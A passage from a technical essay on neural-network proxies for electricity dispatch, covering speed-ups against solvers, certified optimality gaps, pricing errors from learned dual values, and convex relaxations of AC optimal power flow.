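For the largest grid at a 1% tolerance, this is 1/925 − 0.64/711.2, or about 0.02%. The whole batch took 0.77 seconds, of which the networks took 0.64 and the solver about 0.13.

An average case on this grid takes one CPU about 71 milliseconds, so 24 CPUs can solve about 43 of the 240,000 cases in 0.13 seconds. The true number may be lower, because a batch can't finish before its slowest case does, however evenly the CPUs share the work. One or two slow cases could account for the whole 0.13 seconds. At a 2% tolerance, the speed-up of 1,113 is what the networks' time alone would give, which suggests that no cases were left for the solver.

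The share of work left to the solver rises quickly as the tolerance drops below 1%. At 0.5%, between 1.1% and 1.5% of the solver's work remained on the largest grid, equivalent to roughly 2,700 to 3,500 average cases, and the solver took most of the total time. On the smallest grid, the networks trained for a 1% target left half of the work to the solver at 0.5%. Their training did not reward reducing a gap of 0.9%, so many of their dispatches met the 1% tolerance but not the 0.5% one.

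Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the use. In a study of thousands of possible days, an error of this size probably matters less than the error in the weather forecast. In a market, it could add costs every hour, nearly all of which the conventional solver would avoid.

### What the speed-up leaves out

Some of the timing choices favour the solver. The solver's time excludes building the model and assumes perfect sharing, while the networks' time includes moving data to and from the GPU.

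The largest omission on the other side is training time. The solver finishes a batch for the largest grid in 12 minutes, while training the networks takes 70 minutes, so the networks start to save time only with the sixth batch. On the smallest grid, saving time takes about 19 batches. The networks are worth training for a planner who simulates years of operation, or for an operator who repeats the same risk study all day.

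The speed-up also depends on the number of CPUs. With 192 instead of 24, the ideal solver time would fall to 89 seconds and the speed-up at 1% would fall to somewhat more than 100. *GENCO* (2026), which describes a neural solver for grid calculations, compares methods more fairly. It divides each method's total time by the number of solved cases, using the batch size or number of CPU workers that suits that method best.

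The results are for batch simulation. A live market would gain little, because the solver takes well under a second to solve one dispatch of the experiment's simplified problem.

### What the certificate covers

The method can guarantee a feasible dispatch partly because the line limits are soft. If demand at B in the two-bus network rises to 260 MW, the cheapest dispatch in a model with soft limits runs G2 at its maximum of 150 MW and sends 110 MW over a line rated for 100 MW. This dispatch can have a certified gap of zero even though it overloads the line, because no alternative in the model costs less.

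How tightly the gap limits avoidable overloads depends on the penalty. A 1% tolerance on a cost of $1 million leaves room for $10,000 of penalties. If the penalty of 150,000 applies to each megawatt, that allows less than 0.1 MW of overload. But grid models often measure power in units of 100 MW, in which case the penalty would be $1,500 per megawatt and the tolerance would allow almost 7 MW. A user who cares about overloads should set a separate limit on them, which can be checked with the flows the program has already computed.

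The model also leaves out much of what a real dispatch has to respect:

- It has no voltages, reactive power or losses, so a dispatch still needs the AC power flow check.
- It has no reserves, although the example in Van Hentenryck's overview includes them and has a repair step for them.
- The set of running generators never changes. In a real day of 24 hours, units would start and stop.
- It ignores outages. With a limit on every line after the loss of every other line, the largest grid would have about 258 million limits, each with its own dual value.

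The last problem may be less severe than it looks, because only a few of those limits usually affect the cost, and setting the other dual values to zero still gives a valid bound. But a network would have to learn which limits those are, and the experiment doesn't test whether it can.

Changes to the grid weaken the certificate without making it false. If a line fails after training, the program can use the same predictions and recompute the flows and the bound for the remaining lines. The dispatch will probably be worse and the prices less accurate, so more cases will go to the solver.

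### GPU solvers as a rival source of certificates

The comparison so far has been between a GPU and CPUs. Solvers have traditionally run on CPUs because their two main methods are hard to spread over the thousands of small processors in a GPU. The simplex method works in sequence, and the interior-point method repeatedly factorises large matrices.

A newer family of solvers avoids the factorisation. Most of them use the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which starts with a rough dispatch and rough prices and improves both in many cheap steps. For a problem with constraints Ax = d and limits on every variable, one step is

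new x = x − τ (c − Aᵀy), cut off at the limits

new y = y + σ (d − A (2 × new x − x))

where x contains the outputs and flows, y the prices, and τ and σ are step sizes. On the grid, a generator produces more if the price at its bus is above its cost. Power moves towards buses with higher prices. The price rises at buses that are short of power and falls at buses with a surplus.

PDHG therefore produces dual values along with the dispatch, without any training. Both are approximate, because the method stops once the remaining errors are below a tolerance. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (Blin, Gualandi and colleagues, 2026) sets a tighter tolerance and subtracts a margin where a safe bound is needed. For dispatch, one could instead apply the proportional repair to the outputs and the completion formula to the prices. That would give a certified gap after any number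 of steps, so the solver could stop as soon as the gap fell below 1%.

Blin and colleagues solve many linear problems at once, which a study of 240,000 demands also requires. The problems share the matrix A and differ only in their costs or limits, so one large matrix product advances the whole batch by one step. On one test problem, multiplying A by 512 columns took no longer than multiplying it by 32.

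Their results vary widely by problem type. On four families of generated problems, their method was 12 to 489 times faster than the simplex method on 8 CPU threads. On problems from neural network verification, it was 26 times faster on average than the commercial solver Gurobi, which solved them one after another. On most problems from the standard MIPLIB 2017 collection, the simplex method on 28 CPU threads was faster, though it was limited to 200 steps per problem. The simplex method is very good at reusing the solution of one problem to start a similar one. Blin and colleagues criticise an earlier study for ignoring this and so overstating its speed-up. Klamkin and colleagues solved their test cases individually, so their baseline may have the same weakness.

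Other work applies GPU methods to dispatch itself. In a student project for the chip maker AMD, Phillips, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote a PDHG solver and tried it on a security-constrained dispatch problem from an energy trading company (*Accelerating Linear Programming (LP) Algorithm on AMD GPUs*). They report speed-ups of up to 36 times on large problems, but these are for a GPU over a CPU, not for PDHG over the simplex method. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a simulator for training AI controllers, solves batches of DC-OPF problems on a GPU with a related method. It always runs a fixed number of steps, so a certified gap would be a useful test of whether it ran enough of them.

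These solvers are improving quickly. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) released an open GPU solver in *cuPDLPx*, and *H-PDLP* (2026) presented another in October. Gurobi can also run PDHG on NVIDIA GPUs, and *Rapid Concurrent GPU-CPU Solvers for Scalable Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids* (2026) uses a test version of it for unit commitment.

Blin and colleagues did not test dispatch problems, and Klamkin and colleagues did not test a GPU solver, so we can't tell from their results which approach is faster. But we can use the published times to work out how fast a GPU solver would have to be to match the networks. For one batch on the largest grid, the networks need 70 minutes of training and less than a second of use, so a GPU solver would have to take 17.5 milliseconds per dispatch. Over 100 batches with the same networks, it would have to take less than 0.2 milliseconds. A good GPU solver would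 be a strong competitor for a small number of batches, but over thousands of batches it would have to take little more than the roughly 3 microseconds the networks need to check each dispatch.

A GPU solver could also replace the simplex method as the fallback and start from the networks' predictions. Klamkin and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting from predictions made solvers 2 to 25 times faster.

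### A gap that holds with a stated probability

If the certified gap is too wide to be useful, a user can also estimate the true gap. Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025) do this in *Tightening Optimality Gap with Confidence through Conformal Prediction*, using a statistical method that sets error margins from past cases.

The simplest version uses 99 cases that a solver has solved exactly. The user records the percentage by which each learned dispatch exceeded the minimum cost. Suppose the 90th smallest excess is 0.4%. If the next case comes from the same source as the other 99, its excess is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The new dispatch then has at least a 90% chance of costing no more than 0.4% above the minimum.

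Li and colleagues improve on this by using the certified bounds as well. They build four kinds of interval for the minimum cost, choose the kind that is shortest on average, and cut off anything outside the certified bounds. On the 1,354-bus grid, the certified interval had an average width of 3.9% of the minimum cost. Their best method reduced the average to 1.0%, and its intervals contained the true minimum in 89.7% of test cases. On a 118-bus grid, the width fell from 0.28% to 0.10%.

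Choosing among four kinds of interval slightly weakens the guarantee. With a 90% target and 10,000 solved cases for setting the margins, the theorem guarantees a little under 89%.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases, and it can fail badly for some of them. In an earlier version of the method, the intervals contained the true minimum in only about half of the cases with the tightest certified bounds. That version subtracted the same margin from every interval, which left almost nothing of the narrow ones. The final version leaves the certified interval unchanged when it is shorter than a threshold.

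At a 10% error rate, 24,000 intervals in a batch of 240,000 would be wrong, with no indication of which ones. If an operator accepts only the dispatches with the smallest estimated gaps, the accepted cases are no longer a random sample, and more than 10% of their intervals may be wrong. The error rate may also exceed 10% in a heat wave, when demands no longer resemble the past cases. The certified gap holds for any demand because it is calculated for that demand alone.

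The statistical estimate is useful for deciding where to use computing time. If thousands of cases have certified gaps of 4% and the solver has time for only a few hundred, an estimate of the true gaps can help choose which ones to solve. A wrong estimate for one case may waste some solver time or lead to a missed improvement.

Better networks can make the estimate unnecessary. On the same 1,354-bus grid, the networks that Klamkin and colleagues trained on the gap left less than 0.1% of the work to the solver at a 1% tolerance, so nearly every dispatch had a proved gap below 1%. The two papers may have sampled demand differently, but the joint training seems to have guaranteed roughly what the statistical method achieved in nine cases out of ten. It also needed no solved examples, which the statistical method uses to set its margins.

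## Prices taken from a learned dispatch

The self-certifying method predicts a price for every bus along with the dispatch, so a market could use those prices to bill customers and pay generators. Klamkin and colleagues include dual values in their public data partly to support research on electricity markets. But the predicted prices can be far from the correct ones even when they give a tight bound on cost.

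Suppose demand at B in the two-bus network is 101 MW instead of 150, with everything else unchanged. The cheapest dispatch fills the line, so G1 produces 150 MW and G2 produces 1 MW, at a cost of $3,050. One more megawatt at B would have to come from G2, so the right price there is $50. A trained network that overlooks the line limit might predict $20 at both buses:

| | Prices $20 and $50 | Prices $20 and $20 |
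|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | $3,050 | $3,020 |
| Certified gap | 0 | 0.99% |
| Customers at A pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Customers at B pay | $5,050 | $2,020 |
| G1 receives | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| G2 receives | $50 | $20 |
| Left over for the network | $3,000 | $0 |

The wrong prices pass a 1% tolerance, yet customers at B pay $3,030 too little. For any price b at B between $20 and $50, the lower bound is 3,000 + b, so a $1 error in the price changes the bound by $1 and the customers' bill by $101.

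A stricter tolerance doesn't solve this. With 100.01 MW of demand at B, the right price is still $50, but the gap at a price of $20 is only 30 cents, or 0.01%.

Checking G2's profit is a much simpler way to expose the error. G2 produces 1 MW at a cost of $50 and receives $20, so its owner loses $30 and would rather switch it off. This loss equals the entire gap between the dispatch's cost and the lower bound.

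### The gap as lost profit

The two amounts match because of an identity that holds for any prices and any feasible dispatch. Let d be the demand at B, a and b the prices, and f the flow from A to B. Since g1 = 50 + f and g2 = d − f, the customers' payments are

50a + db = a g1 + b g2 + (b − a) f

The first two terms on the right are the generators' revenues. The third is the congestion rent, which is what the network earns if it buys f megawatts at A and sells them at B. Subtracting the generators' costs from both sides gives

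payments − cost = (a − 20) g1 + (b − 50) g2 + (b − a) f

so the payments exceed the cost by the combined profit of G1, G2 and the network. The lower bound derived earlier contains the same three terms, but each takes its best value within its own limits:

payments − lower bound = best profit of G1 + best profit of G2 + best rent of the network

Subtracting the first result from the second leaves

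cost − lower bound = the sum over G1, G2 and the network of (best profit − actual profit)

The duality gap is therefore the total that the generators and the network lose by following the dispatch instead of doing what would pay best at those prices. The same algebra works for any number of buses and for curved cost functions. None of these losses can be negative, so if the gap is $30, no single generator loses more than $30.

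In a convex market (one without on/off decisions or other indivisible choices), the right prices reduce every term to zero for the cheapest dispatch. The resulting conditions, which the bilevel audits used to describe the cheapest dispatch, are called complementary slackness:

- If a generator is strictly between its limits, the price at its bus equals its marginal cost, the cost of its next megawatt-hour.
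- If it is at its maximum, the price is at least its marginal cost, and if it is at its minimum, the price is at most its marginal cost.
- If a line has spare capacity, its dual value is zero.

Checking them takes about one comparison per generator and one per line.

A dispatch that has gone through the proportional repair will rarely pass exactly, so an auditor has to allow some tolerance. That tolerance should apply to the loss per megawatt-hour as well as to the total. In the example, the $30 loss is 1% of the system's cost but 60% of G2's cost of producing its one megawatt-hour.

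The line condition matters too. If demand at B is 99.5 MW, G1 can serve everyone and the right price at both buses is $20. Suppose the trained model predicts $50 at B. Neither generator's owner has a reason to object, because G2 is off at a price that only equals its cost and G1 receives $20. But the line has 0.5 MW of spare capacity and a $30 price difference between its ends, which leaves $15 of rent uncollected. The certified gap is 0.5%, but customers at B pay $4,975 instead of $1,990.

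Other price errors produce a large gap even when they are small. With 101 MW at B, a price of $50.20 would make it more profitable for G2's owner to run at 150 MW instead of 1 MW. The lost profit is 149 × $0.20, or $29.80, so a price 20 cents too high produces almost the same gap as a price $30 too low. Unlike the bill, which depends on consumption, the gap depends on how much owners would want to change their output at the wrong price.

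Suppose a system costs $1 million an hour to run. Paying one 500 MW generator $20 per megawatt-hour less than its cost would account for an entire 1% gap. If that generator sets the price for 10,000 MW of demand, customers pay $200,000 too little for the hour. This pricing error would be harmless in a planning study that only needs total costs.

### When several prices are right

With exactly 100 MW of demand at B, the line is full, G2 is off and the cheapest dispatch costs $3,000. One more megawatt at B would cost $50, but one less would save only $20. Every price at B from $20 to $50 gives a lower bound of $3,000, so all of these prices are optimal dual values and pass the complementary slackness test. Customers at B could owe anything from $2,000 to $5,000, depending on which price is used. The generators receive the same amount in every case, and anything customers at B pay above $2,000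 goes to the network as congestion rent.

An optimality certificate cannot determine which of these prices to use, so the market needs a stated rule, such as the cost of the next megawatt, the saving from the last one, or the midpoint. Anyone can then check whether the price follows the rule. Under the first rule, the price should be the highest optimal one. A zero gap at a price of $50 proves that $50 is optimal. If b is an optimal price, serving 101 MW at B must cost at least 3,000 + b dollars. A feasible dispatch that serves this demand for $3,050 therefore proves that no optimal price is above $50.

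Quadratic costs make the dispatch unique, but they don't always make the prices unique, contrary to what Dvorkin and Fioretto (2023) state in *Price-Aware Deep Learning for Electricity Markets*. If the cost curves of G1 and G2 bend slightly upwards, the line can still be exactly full with G2 at zero output, and B's price can still lie anywhere between the two marginal costs.

The ambiguity at a demand of exactly 100 MW also affects training data. When several dual solutions are optimal, the solver's algorithm determines which one becomes the training label. A simplex solver returns an extreme point of the optimal set, such as $20 or $50, while an interior-point solver usually returns a value in between. A network trained on these labels would learn this artifact of the solver as if it were a pricing rule.

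### Predicting prices

Early experiments show why average accuracy is a poor guide to learned prices. In *AI Driven Near Real-time Locational Marginal Pricing Method*, Jami, Kardoš and colleagues (2023) trained three tree-based models and two neural networks to predict DC-OPF prices directly from demand and a measure of line capacity at each bus. They used four grids with 30 to 1,888 buses and 5,000 solved cases for each. On new cases of the same kind, the average error was below 1% of the true price on the smallest grid and below 2% on two others. On the 1,354-bus grid, it ranged from about 3.5% to more than 5%.

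Jami and colleagues also tested the models with 10% less line capacity, with a missing line and with a missing generator. The average error stayed within 6% throughout. But they note that their data contain very few cases in which the grid operates near its limits, and suggest that this is why reducing line capacity made so little difference. The inputs don't include which generators are available, so the models could not have responded to a missing one. On the larger grids, the outages probably didn't change the prices much.

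An average over such cases can hide the errors that matter. Suppose demand at B exceeds 100 MW in 2% of test cases and a model always predicts a price of $20. Its average error at B is 1.2%, but it is wrong by 60% every time the line limit affects the price.

The models were roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the solver, not counting the time the solver needed to produce the training data. They predict prices but not a dispatch, so an auditor would need a feasible dispatch from another source to compute a gap.

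Another approach predicts which lines will be full and calculates the prices from that prediction. *Machine Learning for Electricity Market Clearing* (2022) describes such a method for the 118-bus system. The commitment schedule determines which generators have a fixed output, and a neural network then predicts which lines will be full. Linear equations set the flow on each of those lines to its limit, balance supply and demand, and make the price at each remaining generator equal to its marginal cost. Solving the equations gives both the dispatch and the prices.

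When the network identifies the right lines, the result matches the solver's almost exactly. For the hardest of the 15 commitment schedules, the number of misidentified lines was up to 25% of the number of full lines. Training on more cases often increased the number of these errors but generally improved the prices. The paper's explanation is that missing a line with a large dual value does more harm than several mistakes about unimportant lines.

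The paper also tests whether the results have the properties a market needs. These are the shares of test cases that passed, for three levels of random variation in the loads:

| Variation in loads | Customers' payments cover generators' revenues | Strong duality | Every generator recovers its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 35% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 6% |

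The high scores for strong duality are weak evidence that the dispatch is optimal. The test multiplies each line's dual value by its spare capacity and checks that the products add up to zero. But the equations force every line marked as full to have no spare capacity and every other line to have a dual value of zero, so each product is zero whichever lines the neural network marks. If the network failed to mark the line in the two-bus example as full, the solution could overload it and set a single price for both buses, and the test would still pass. A useful audit would also check the flows on the unmarked lines, the signs of the dual values and the limits of the generators.

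The cost recovery test is more informative because the equations guarantee the result only for generators whose output is free to vary. The failures therefore probably come from generators with a fixed output that no longer suits the new loads. Even exact prices can cause a loss for a generator that has to run at its minimum output, and *Machine Learning for Electricity Market Clearing* gives no comparable pass rates for the solver's own prices. It suggests covering the shortfalls with payments outside the market.

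A learned forecast can distort prices even when a solver calculates them. Suppose demand at B, minus local wind power, is 101 MW, but the forecast is 99 MW. The solver returns a price of $20 with a perfect certificate for the forecast demand, but the correct price for the actual demand is $50.

Dvorkin and Fioretto measured this effect by adding one wind farm to each of six test systems with 14 to 118 buses. They trained a network to forecast the farm's output and used a solver to clear the market. The root-mean-square price error ranged from $0.62 per megawatt-hour on the 14-bus system, where no line was ever full, to $11.15 on a 39-bus system with congestion. On the 118-bus system, a forecast error of about 2.3 MWh on a 500 MW farm led to a price error of $3.59, and to $11.32 in the worst tenth of cases. A few buses accounted for most of the differences in price errors between locations.

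Training the forecasting network to reduce price errors as well as wind errors lowered the price error on the 118-bus system to $2.88 but raised the wind error to 2.6 MWh. The less accurate wind forecast gave more accurate prices because its errors distorted the market result less.

### When a neural network stands in for a constraint

Some limits are too complicated to write into a dispatch problem. One is the limit on how far the grid's frequency may drop after a large generator fails, which engineers check by simulation. Garcia, LoGiudice and colleagues (2025), in *Transient Stability-Constrained OPF*, trained a neural network on such simulations to classify dispatches as stable or unstable. They then added the network to an AC-OPF problem as a constraint requiring its output to reach a chosen threshold.

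The new constraint has a dual value γ like any other, and it changes the prices. The price for generator j at bus i becomes

price = λᵢ + γ × (change in the neural network's output per extra megawatt from generator j)

where λᵢ is the dual value of power balance at the bus. Suppose λᵢ is $40 and γ is $500 per unit of the network's output. If an extra megawatt from one generator lowers the output by 0.002, its price is $39. If an extra megawatt from a second generator at the same bus lowers it by 0.01, perhaps because that generator has little headroom left to respond to a failure, its price is only $35.

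The price thus depends directly on the trained network's slope, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure. Two networks could classify every test dispatch correctly and still place the boundary between stable and unstable dispatches at slightly different angles, which would lead to different prices. Retraining could change what a generator earns even if nothing on the grid has changed.

Different prices at the same bus are unpopular in electricity markets. Garcia and colleagues explain that an investor who sees such prices can't tell what a new generator there would earn, because the characteristics behind each price are confidential. The problem disappears if the neural network receives only the net power injected at each bus and, optionally, the total reserve. All generators at a bus then face the same energy price, and the reserve can have its own price.

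This choice can make the classifier less reliable. In tests on a 37-bus model of Hawaii with random loads, 12.8% of the dispatches were unstable without the stability constraint. When the classifier took each generator's output and each load as inputs, a strict enough threshold made every dispatch stable. When it took only the net injections, 4.6% were still unstable. The Texas grid operator already uses a simpler version of the idea, with linear reserve requirements that it fits to detailed simulations.

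Garcia and his co-authors prove that, if the reserve prices are not negative, no generator could earn more at their prices by producing a different amount. The proof holds even if the dispatch is not the cheapest, and it covers local minima, local maxima and saddle points. In the two-bus market, zero lost profit for every participant, including the network, proved that the dispatch was optimal. Here the generators lose no profit, and any excess cost comes from the nonconvex AC network or the learned constraint, so an auditor who checks only the generators' profits would miss it.

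### Nearly equal costs, different payments

On/off decisions can also mean that no prices support even the cheapest schedule. Suppose that starting G2 costs $500. With 101 MW of demand at B, G2 still has to run, and at a price of $50 its owner loses the full $500. A higher price reduces the loss slightly, but above $53.33 the owner would prefer to run at full output. The total lost profit is at least $497 at any price, even though the dispatch is optimal. US operators usually handle this with make-whole payments, which cover any offered costs that a generator doesn't recover from energy and reserve prices over the day.

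Near-optimal schedules with almost the same total cost can also give individual generators significantly different profits. Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997) found this in *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, where they simulated an auction using scheduling software based on a program from the Californian utility PG&E. In their simulation, generators that often set the price fared worst.

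The companion study by Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997), *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, considered 17 units. It also raised an incentive problem, according to *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008). If owners know that their income depends on which near-optimal schedule the software finds, they may misstate their costs to influence it. A single utility that owned all the generators would be little affected by which schedule it got, as long as the total cost was low.

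Sioshansi and colleagues repeated the analysis with actual offers from all 276 dispatchable units in the New England market. They first used Lagrangian relaxation, an older method that searches for good prices, finds each unit's best schedule at those prices, and then repairs the combined schedule to meet demand. Its 11 schedules cost 0.5% to 1.8% more than the optimum. In each, 109 to 141 units earned a different surplus (revenue minus offered costs) than in the optimal schedule. All 11 also produced a price more than $45 too high in one evening hour.

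They then used branch and bound, the method that most solvers use for on/off decisions, and examined the schedules it found before the optimum. The first schedule cost only $398 more than the optimum of about $8.1 million, a gap of 0.005%, but its price in one hour was $114.95 instead of $59.72. The $114.95 figure needs some caution, because the paper also reports that, with make-whole payments, no unit's surplus in this schedule changed by more than $0.02 per megawatt-hour. A price increase of $55 for one hour should have added about $2 per megawatt-hour for a unit that runs steadily all day.

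The results from a more complete model of the same market are easier to interpret. This model also includes price-sensitive demand, so it maximises the total benefit from trade, which was $10.9 million at the optimum. The solver found 38 other schedules first. Five of them, in the order it found them, show how loosely the shortfall and the payments are related:

| Shortfall from the optimum | Shortfall, % | Average change in a unit's surplus, per MWh | Largest change, per MWh | Largest price difference |
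|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13,987 | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 | 7.2% |
| $6,768 | 0.06% | $0.20 | $5.61 | 5.0% |
| $306 | 0.003% | $0.01 | $0.73 | 0.5% |
| $111 | 0.001% | $0.26 | $1.08 | 4.6% |
| $0.09 | under 0.000001% | $0.01 | $0.07 | 1.4% |

These figures already include make-whole payments. Cutting the shortfall from $13,987 to $6,768 increased the average change in surplus fivefold. The last schedule was nine cents short of the optimum, but one of its hourly prices still differed by 1.4%. The differences would disappear only if the operator solved the problem completely, which was not possible in the time available when the paper appeared. Even then, two schedules might both be optimal and result in payments to different generators.

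In the simpler model, two of the units had submitted identical offers. The optimal schedule gave them the same instructions, but every earlier schedule from branch and bound gave them different ones. Sioshansi and his co-authors warn that market participants may regard prices from Lagrangian relaxation as a "black box", because the repair step often determines which unit sets the price. A learned scheduler with a repair step would be open to the same complaint. Retraining it could shift income between two identical units without changing the total cost, and the shift would not show up in a certified gap.

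## Lower bounds on cost for AC optimal power flow

In the convex dispatch models, finding prices that match a dispatch can prove that both are optimal. With the full AC equations, a feasible dispatch can have prices that match it exactly and still cost several times the minimum.

The line from the power flow section shows how. It has a reactance of 0.1 and a resistance of 0.01 per unit, both voltages are held at 1.0, and a customer at the far end needs 100 MW. A generator at the near end produces power for $20 per megawatt-hour. If reactive power has no limits, two angles meet the demand exactly. At 5.83 degrees, the line loses 1 MW, so the generator produces 101 MW for $2,020 per hour. At 162.75 degrees, the line loses 387 MW, so the generator produces 487 MW for $9,743 per hour.

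Both solutions satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for optimality. These require a feasible point and a set of dual values showing that no small change can reduce the cost to first order without breaking a constraint. For the expensive solution, the dual values are $20 at the near end and $18.80 at the far end, which look like ordinary prices. In a convex problem, satisfying the KKT conditions proves that a solution is the cheapest. This problem is not convex, so the conditions only describe the area close to a point, and a solver that starts near 160 degrees would stop at the expensive solution.

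As in the earlier example, any realistic limit on reactive power would rule out this solution. On larger networks, local optima can be much more plausible, and conventional solvers do stop at them, as in Afrin and Ardakanian's 14-bus tests.

### Why optimality has no short proof in general

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. If the answer to "Can a dispatch serve this load for less than $5,000?" is yes, the dispatch itself is a short proof (leaving aside voltages that can't be written out exactly). If the answer is no, the proof has to rule out every dispatch. In a linear model the dual values do this, so both answers have short proofs.

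The star network from the hardness proof for AC feasibility, where each line delivers its full amount or nothing, has no such shortcut. Suppose its lines carry 4, 7, 9 and 15 units and the load is 21, which no combination of lines delivers exactly. The operator may shed part of the load, keeping active and reactive power in the same proportion as before. The first three lines deliver 20 units, so shedding 1 is enough, and checking this only requires adding three numbers. Proving that 1 unit is necessary requires showing that no combination delivers 21, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra line.

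As with proofs of infeasibility, short proofs for every such claim would make NP and coNP the same class, because every problem in NP can be translated into one about sums of this kind. If the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, any fast method for computing lower bounds on AC cost will sometimes fall short of the true minimum. *Dual Conic Proxies for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Qiu, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) points to the usual compromise, which is to solve convex relaxations of AC-OPF. These can be solved in polynomial time and still give valid lower bounds.

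The star network also shows the drawback of the compromise. A convex relaxation of the network equations also allows averages of their solutions, so it can run every line at 60% of its full amount and deliver exactly 21 units. Its lower bound on load shedding is therefore zero, which makes the 1 unit that has to be shed look avoidable.

### Building the cone relaxation

The most widely used relaxation for large networks is the second-order cone relaxation. Rafiei and Chevalier (2026), in *Activate the Dual Cones*, build the version that Jabr introduced, in three steps:

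1. Replace the products of voltages with new variables. Each bus i gets w = Vᵢ², and each line from i to j gets c = VᵢVⱼ cos θ and s = VᵢVⱼ sin θ. The power flows are linear in these variables.
2. By definition, c² + s² = wᵢwⱼ. Replace this equation with the inequality c² + s² ≤ wᵢwⱼ, which describes a convex set.
3. Drop the condition that the angle differences around every loop add up to zero.

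On the worked line, both values of w are 1, and the flows are

power sent = G (1 − c) + K s

power received = K s − G (1 − c)

where G = 0.99 and K = 9.9 follow from the resistance and reactance. The real physics allows only points on the circle c² + s² = 1, while the relaxation also allows the points inside it. The line loses 2G(1 − c), so the cheapest point has the largest possible c. This point lies on the circle, at 5.83 degrees. The minimum of the relaxation is therefore $2,020, which proves that the first solution is optimal and gives the second a certified gap of 382%.

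As in the linear case, the bound doesn't require solving the relaxation. Any price b at the far end gives

L(b) = 100 × [ b + G(20 + b) − √( G²(20 + b)² + K²(b − 20)² ) ]

| Price at the far end | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| $18.80 | $1,700 |
| $20.00 | $2,000 |
| $20.41 | $2,020 |
| $21.00 | $1,981 |

The first price comes from the bad solution and gives a bound of $1,700, far below that solution's cost of $9,743. The prices fit the solution locally but fail when used to compute a bound.

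On a larger network, every cone constraint also has dual values, which must satisfy a cone condition of their own. A set of dual values that meets all the conditions is called dual-feasible, and it always gives

bound ≤ minimum of the relaxation ≤ minimum AC cost ≤ cost of the proposed dispatch

### What the loops add

The cone relaxation is exact on the worked line partly because a single line has no loop. Suppose instead that three buses X, Y and Z form a triangle. Each line has a reactance of 0.1 and no resistance, and all voltages are 1.0. Z needs 150 MW, which can come from a $20 generator at X or a $50 generator at Z. The line from X to Z can carry 60 MW and the other two lines 100 MW each.

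A flow of 60 MW on the direct line requires an angle difference of 3.44 degrees between X and Z. The same difference is split over the two lines through Y, 1.72 degrees on each, so that route carries 30 MW. X can therefore send only 90 MW in total, and the cheapest dispatch costs 90 × 20 + 60 × 50 = $4,800. The cone relaxation drops the loop condition, so the angle differences through Y no longer have to add up to 3.44 degrees. In its solution, that route carries 90 MW and X serves the whole load, which gives a lower bound of $3,000. Measured against this bound, even the optimal dispatch has a certified gap of 60%.

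The DC model keeps the loop condition and finds the right cost of $4,800, but its result is not a lower bound. If equipment at Y raised the voltage there to 1.05, the route through Y would carry 31.5 MW and the AC cost would fall to $4,755. DC-OPF is an approximation whose minimum can be above or below the AC minimum, so an auditor can't use its dual values to certify an AC dispatch.

### The semidefinite relaxation

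A stronger relaxation, called the semidefinite relaxation, keeps some of the information about loops. *Comparative Evaluation of SDP, SOCP, and QC Convex Relaxations* (Keskin, 2026) derives it from a matrix W of the products of all pairs of complex voltages. If W comes from actual voltages, it is positive semidefinite, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is negative, and it has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. The relaxation keeps W positive semidefinite but drops the rank requirement. If the solution still has rank one, the voltages can be recovered from it and the relaxation is exact.

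In the triangle, when W is positive semidefinite, the angles around the loop can be inconsistent only if the values of c shrink, and a line with a smaller c absorbs more reactive power. Serving all 150 MW from X would require the three lines to absorb more than 400 Mvar in total, compared with about 20 in the cone solution. If the equipment at the three buses can supply only 100 Mvar, X can send at most about 103 MW in the semidefinite relaxation. The bound then rises to roughly $4,400, and the certified gap of the best dispatch falls from 60% to 9%.

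The semidefinite relaxation is stronger but takes more computation. The cone relaxation has one small constraint per line, or 1,991 for the 1,354-bus European system. The semidefinite relaxation has a single constraint on a matrix with 1.8 million entries. Solvers can replace it with constraints on smaller, overlapping blocks, which Keskin calls the chordal version. With such techniques, specialised software has solved cases with about 10,000 buses in minutes, but one with 82,000 buses took eight hours. Keskin also describes moment relaxations, which can close the remaining gap completely but are practical only for very small systems.

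A relaxation gives a valid bound only if none of its simplifications excludes a dispatch that the real limits allow. Keskin's formulation replaces the limit on a line's current with a stricter limit on its power, equal to the current limit times the lowest permitted voltage. If the current limit is 1.0 per unit and the lowest voltage is 0.9, the new limit is 90 MW. A line carrying 95 MW at a voltage of 1.0 is within its real limit but violates the new one.

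Keskin also tests the quadratic convex relaxation, which encloses the sine and cosine curves between simpler functions and needs a range for the angle across each line. Where the data give no reliable range, Keskin estimates one from sampled operating points, but the true optimum could lie outside it. Either simplification can make the bound false for the original problem, even if the solver works perfectly.

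### Two sources of the gap

The certified gap of an AC dispatch is the sum of two amounts:

cost − bound = (cost − minimum AC cost) + (minimum AC cost − bound)

The gap between a dispatch's cost and the lower bound is the dispatch's true excess cost plus the looseness of the bound. As with the linear bounds, an operator usually knows only the total. In the AC case, though, even the best dual values can leave the bound loose.

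In *Dual Conic Proxy for Semidefinite Relaxation of AC Optimal Power Flow*, Qiu, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) measured how loose the bounds are on five standard test systems. They varied the loads to create 20,000 cases for each system and kept 5% for testing. The table shows how far each bound falls, on average, below the cost that the solver Ipopt found, as a percentage of that cost. The "learned" bounds come from neural networks.

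| Buses | Cone relaxation, solved | Semidefinite relaxation, solved | Cone relaxation, learned | Semidefinite relaxation, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.40% |
| 30 | 21.06% | 0.03% | 24.34% | 23.76% |
| 118 | 0.84% | 0.04% | 2.11% | 0.71% |
| 300 | 2.01% | 0.37% | 5.58% | 5.69% |
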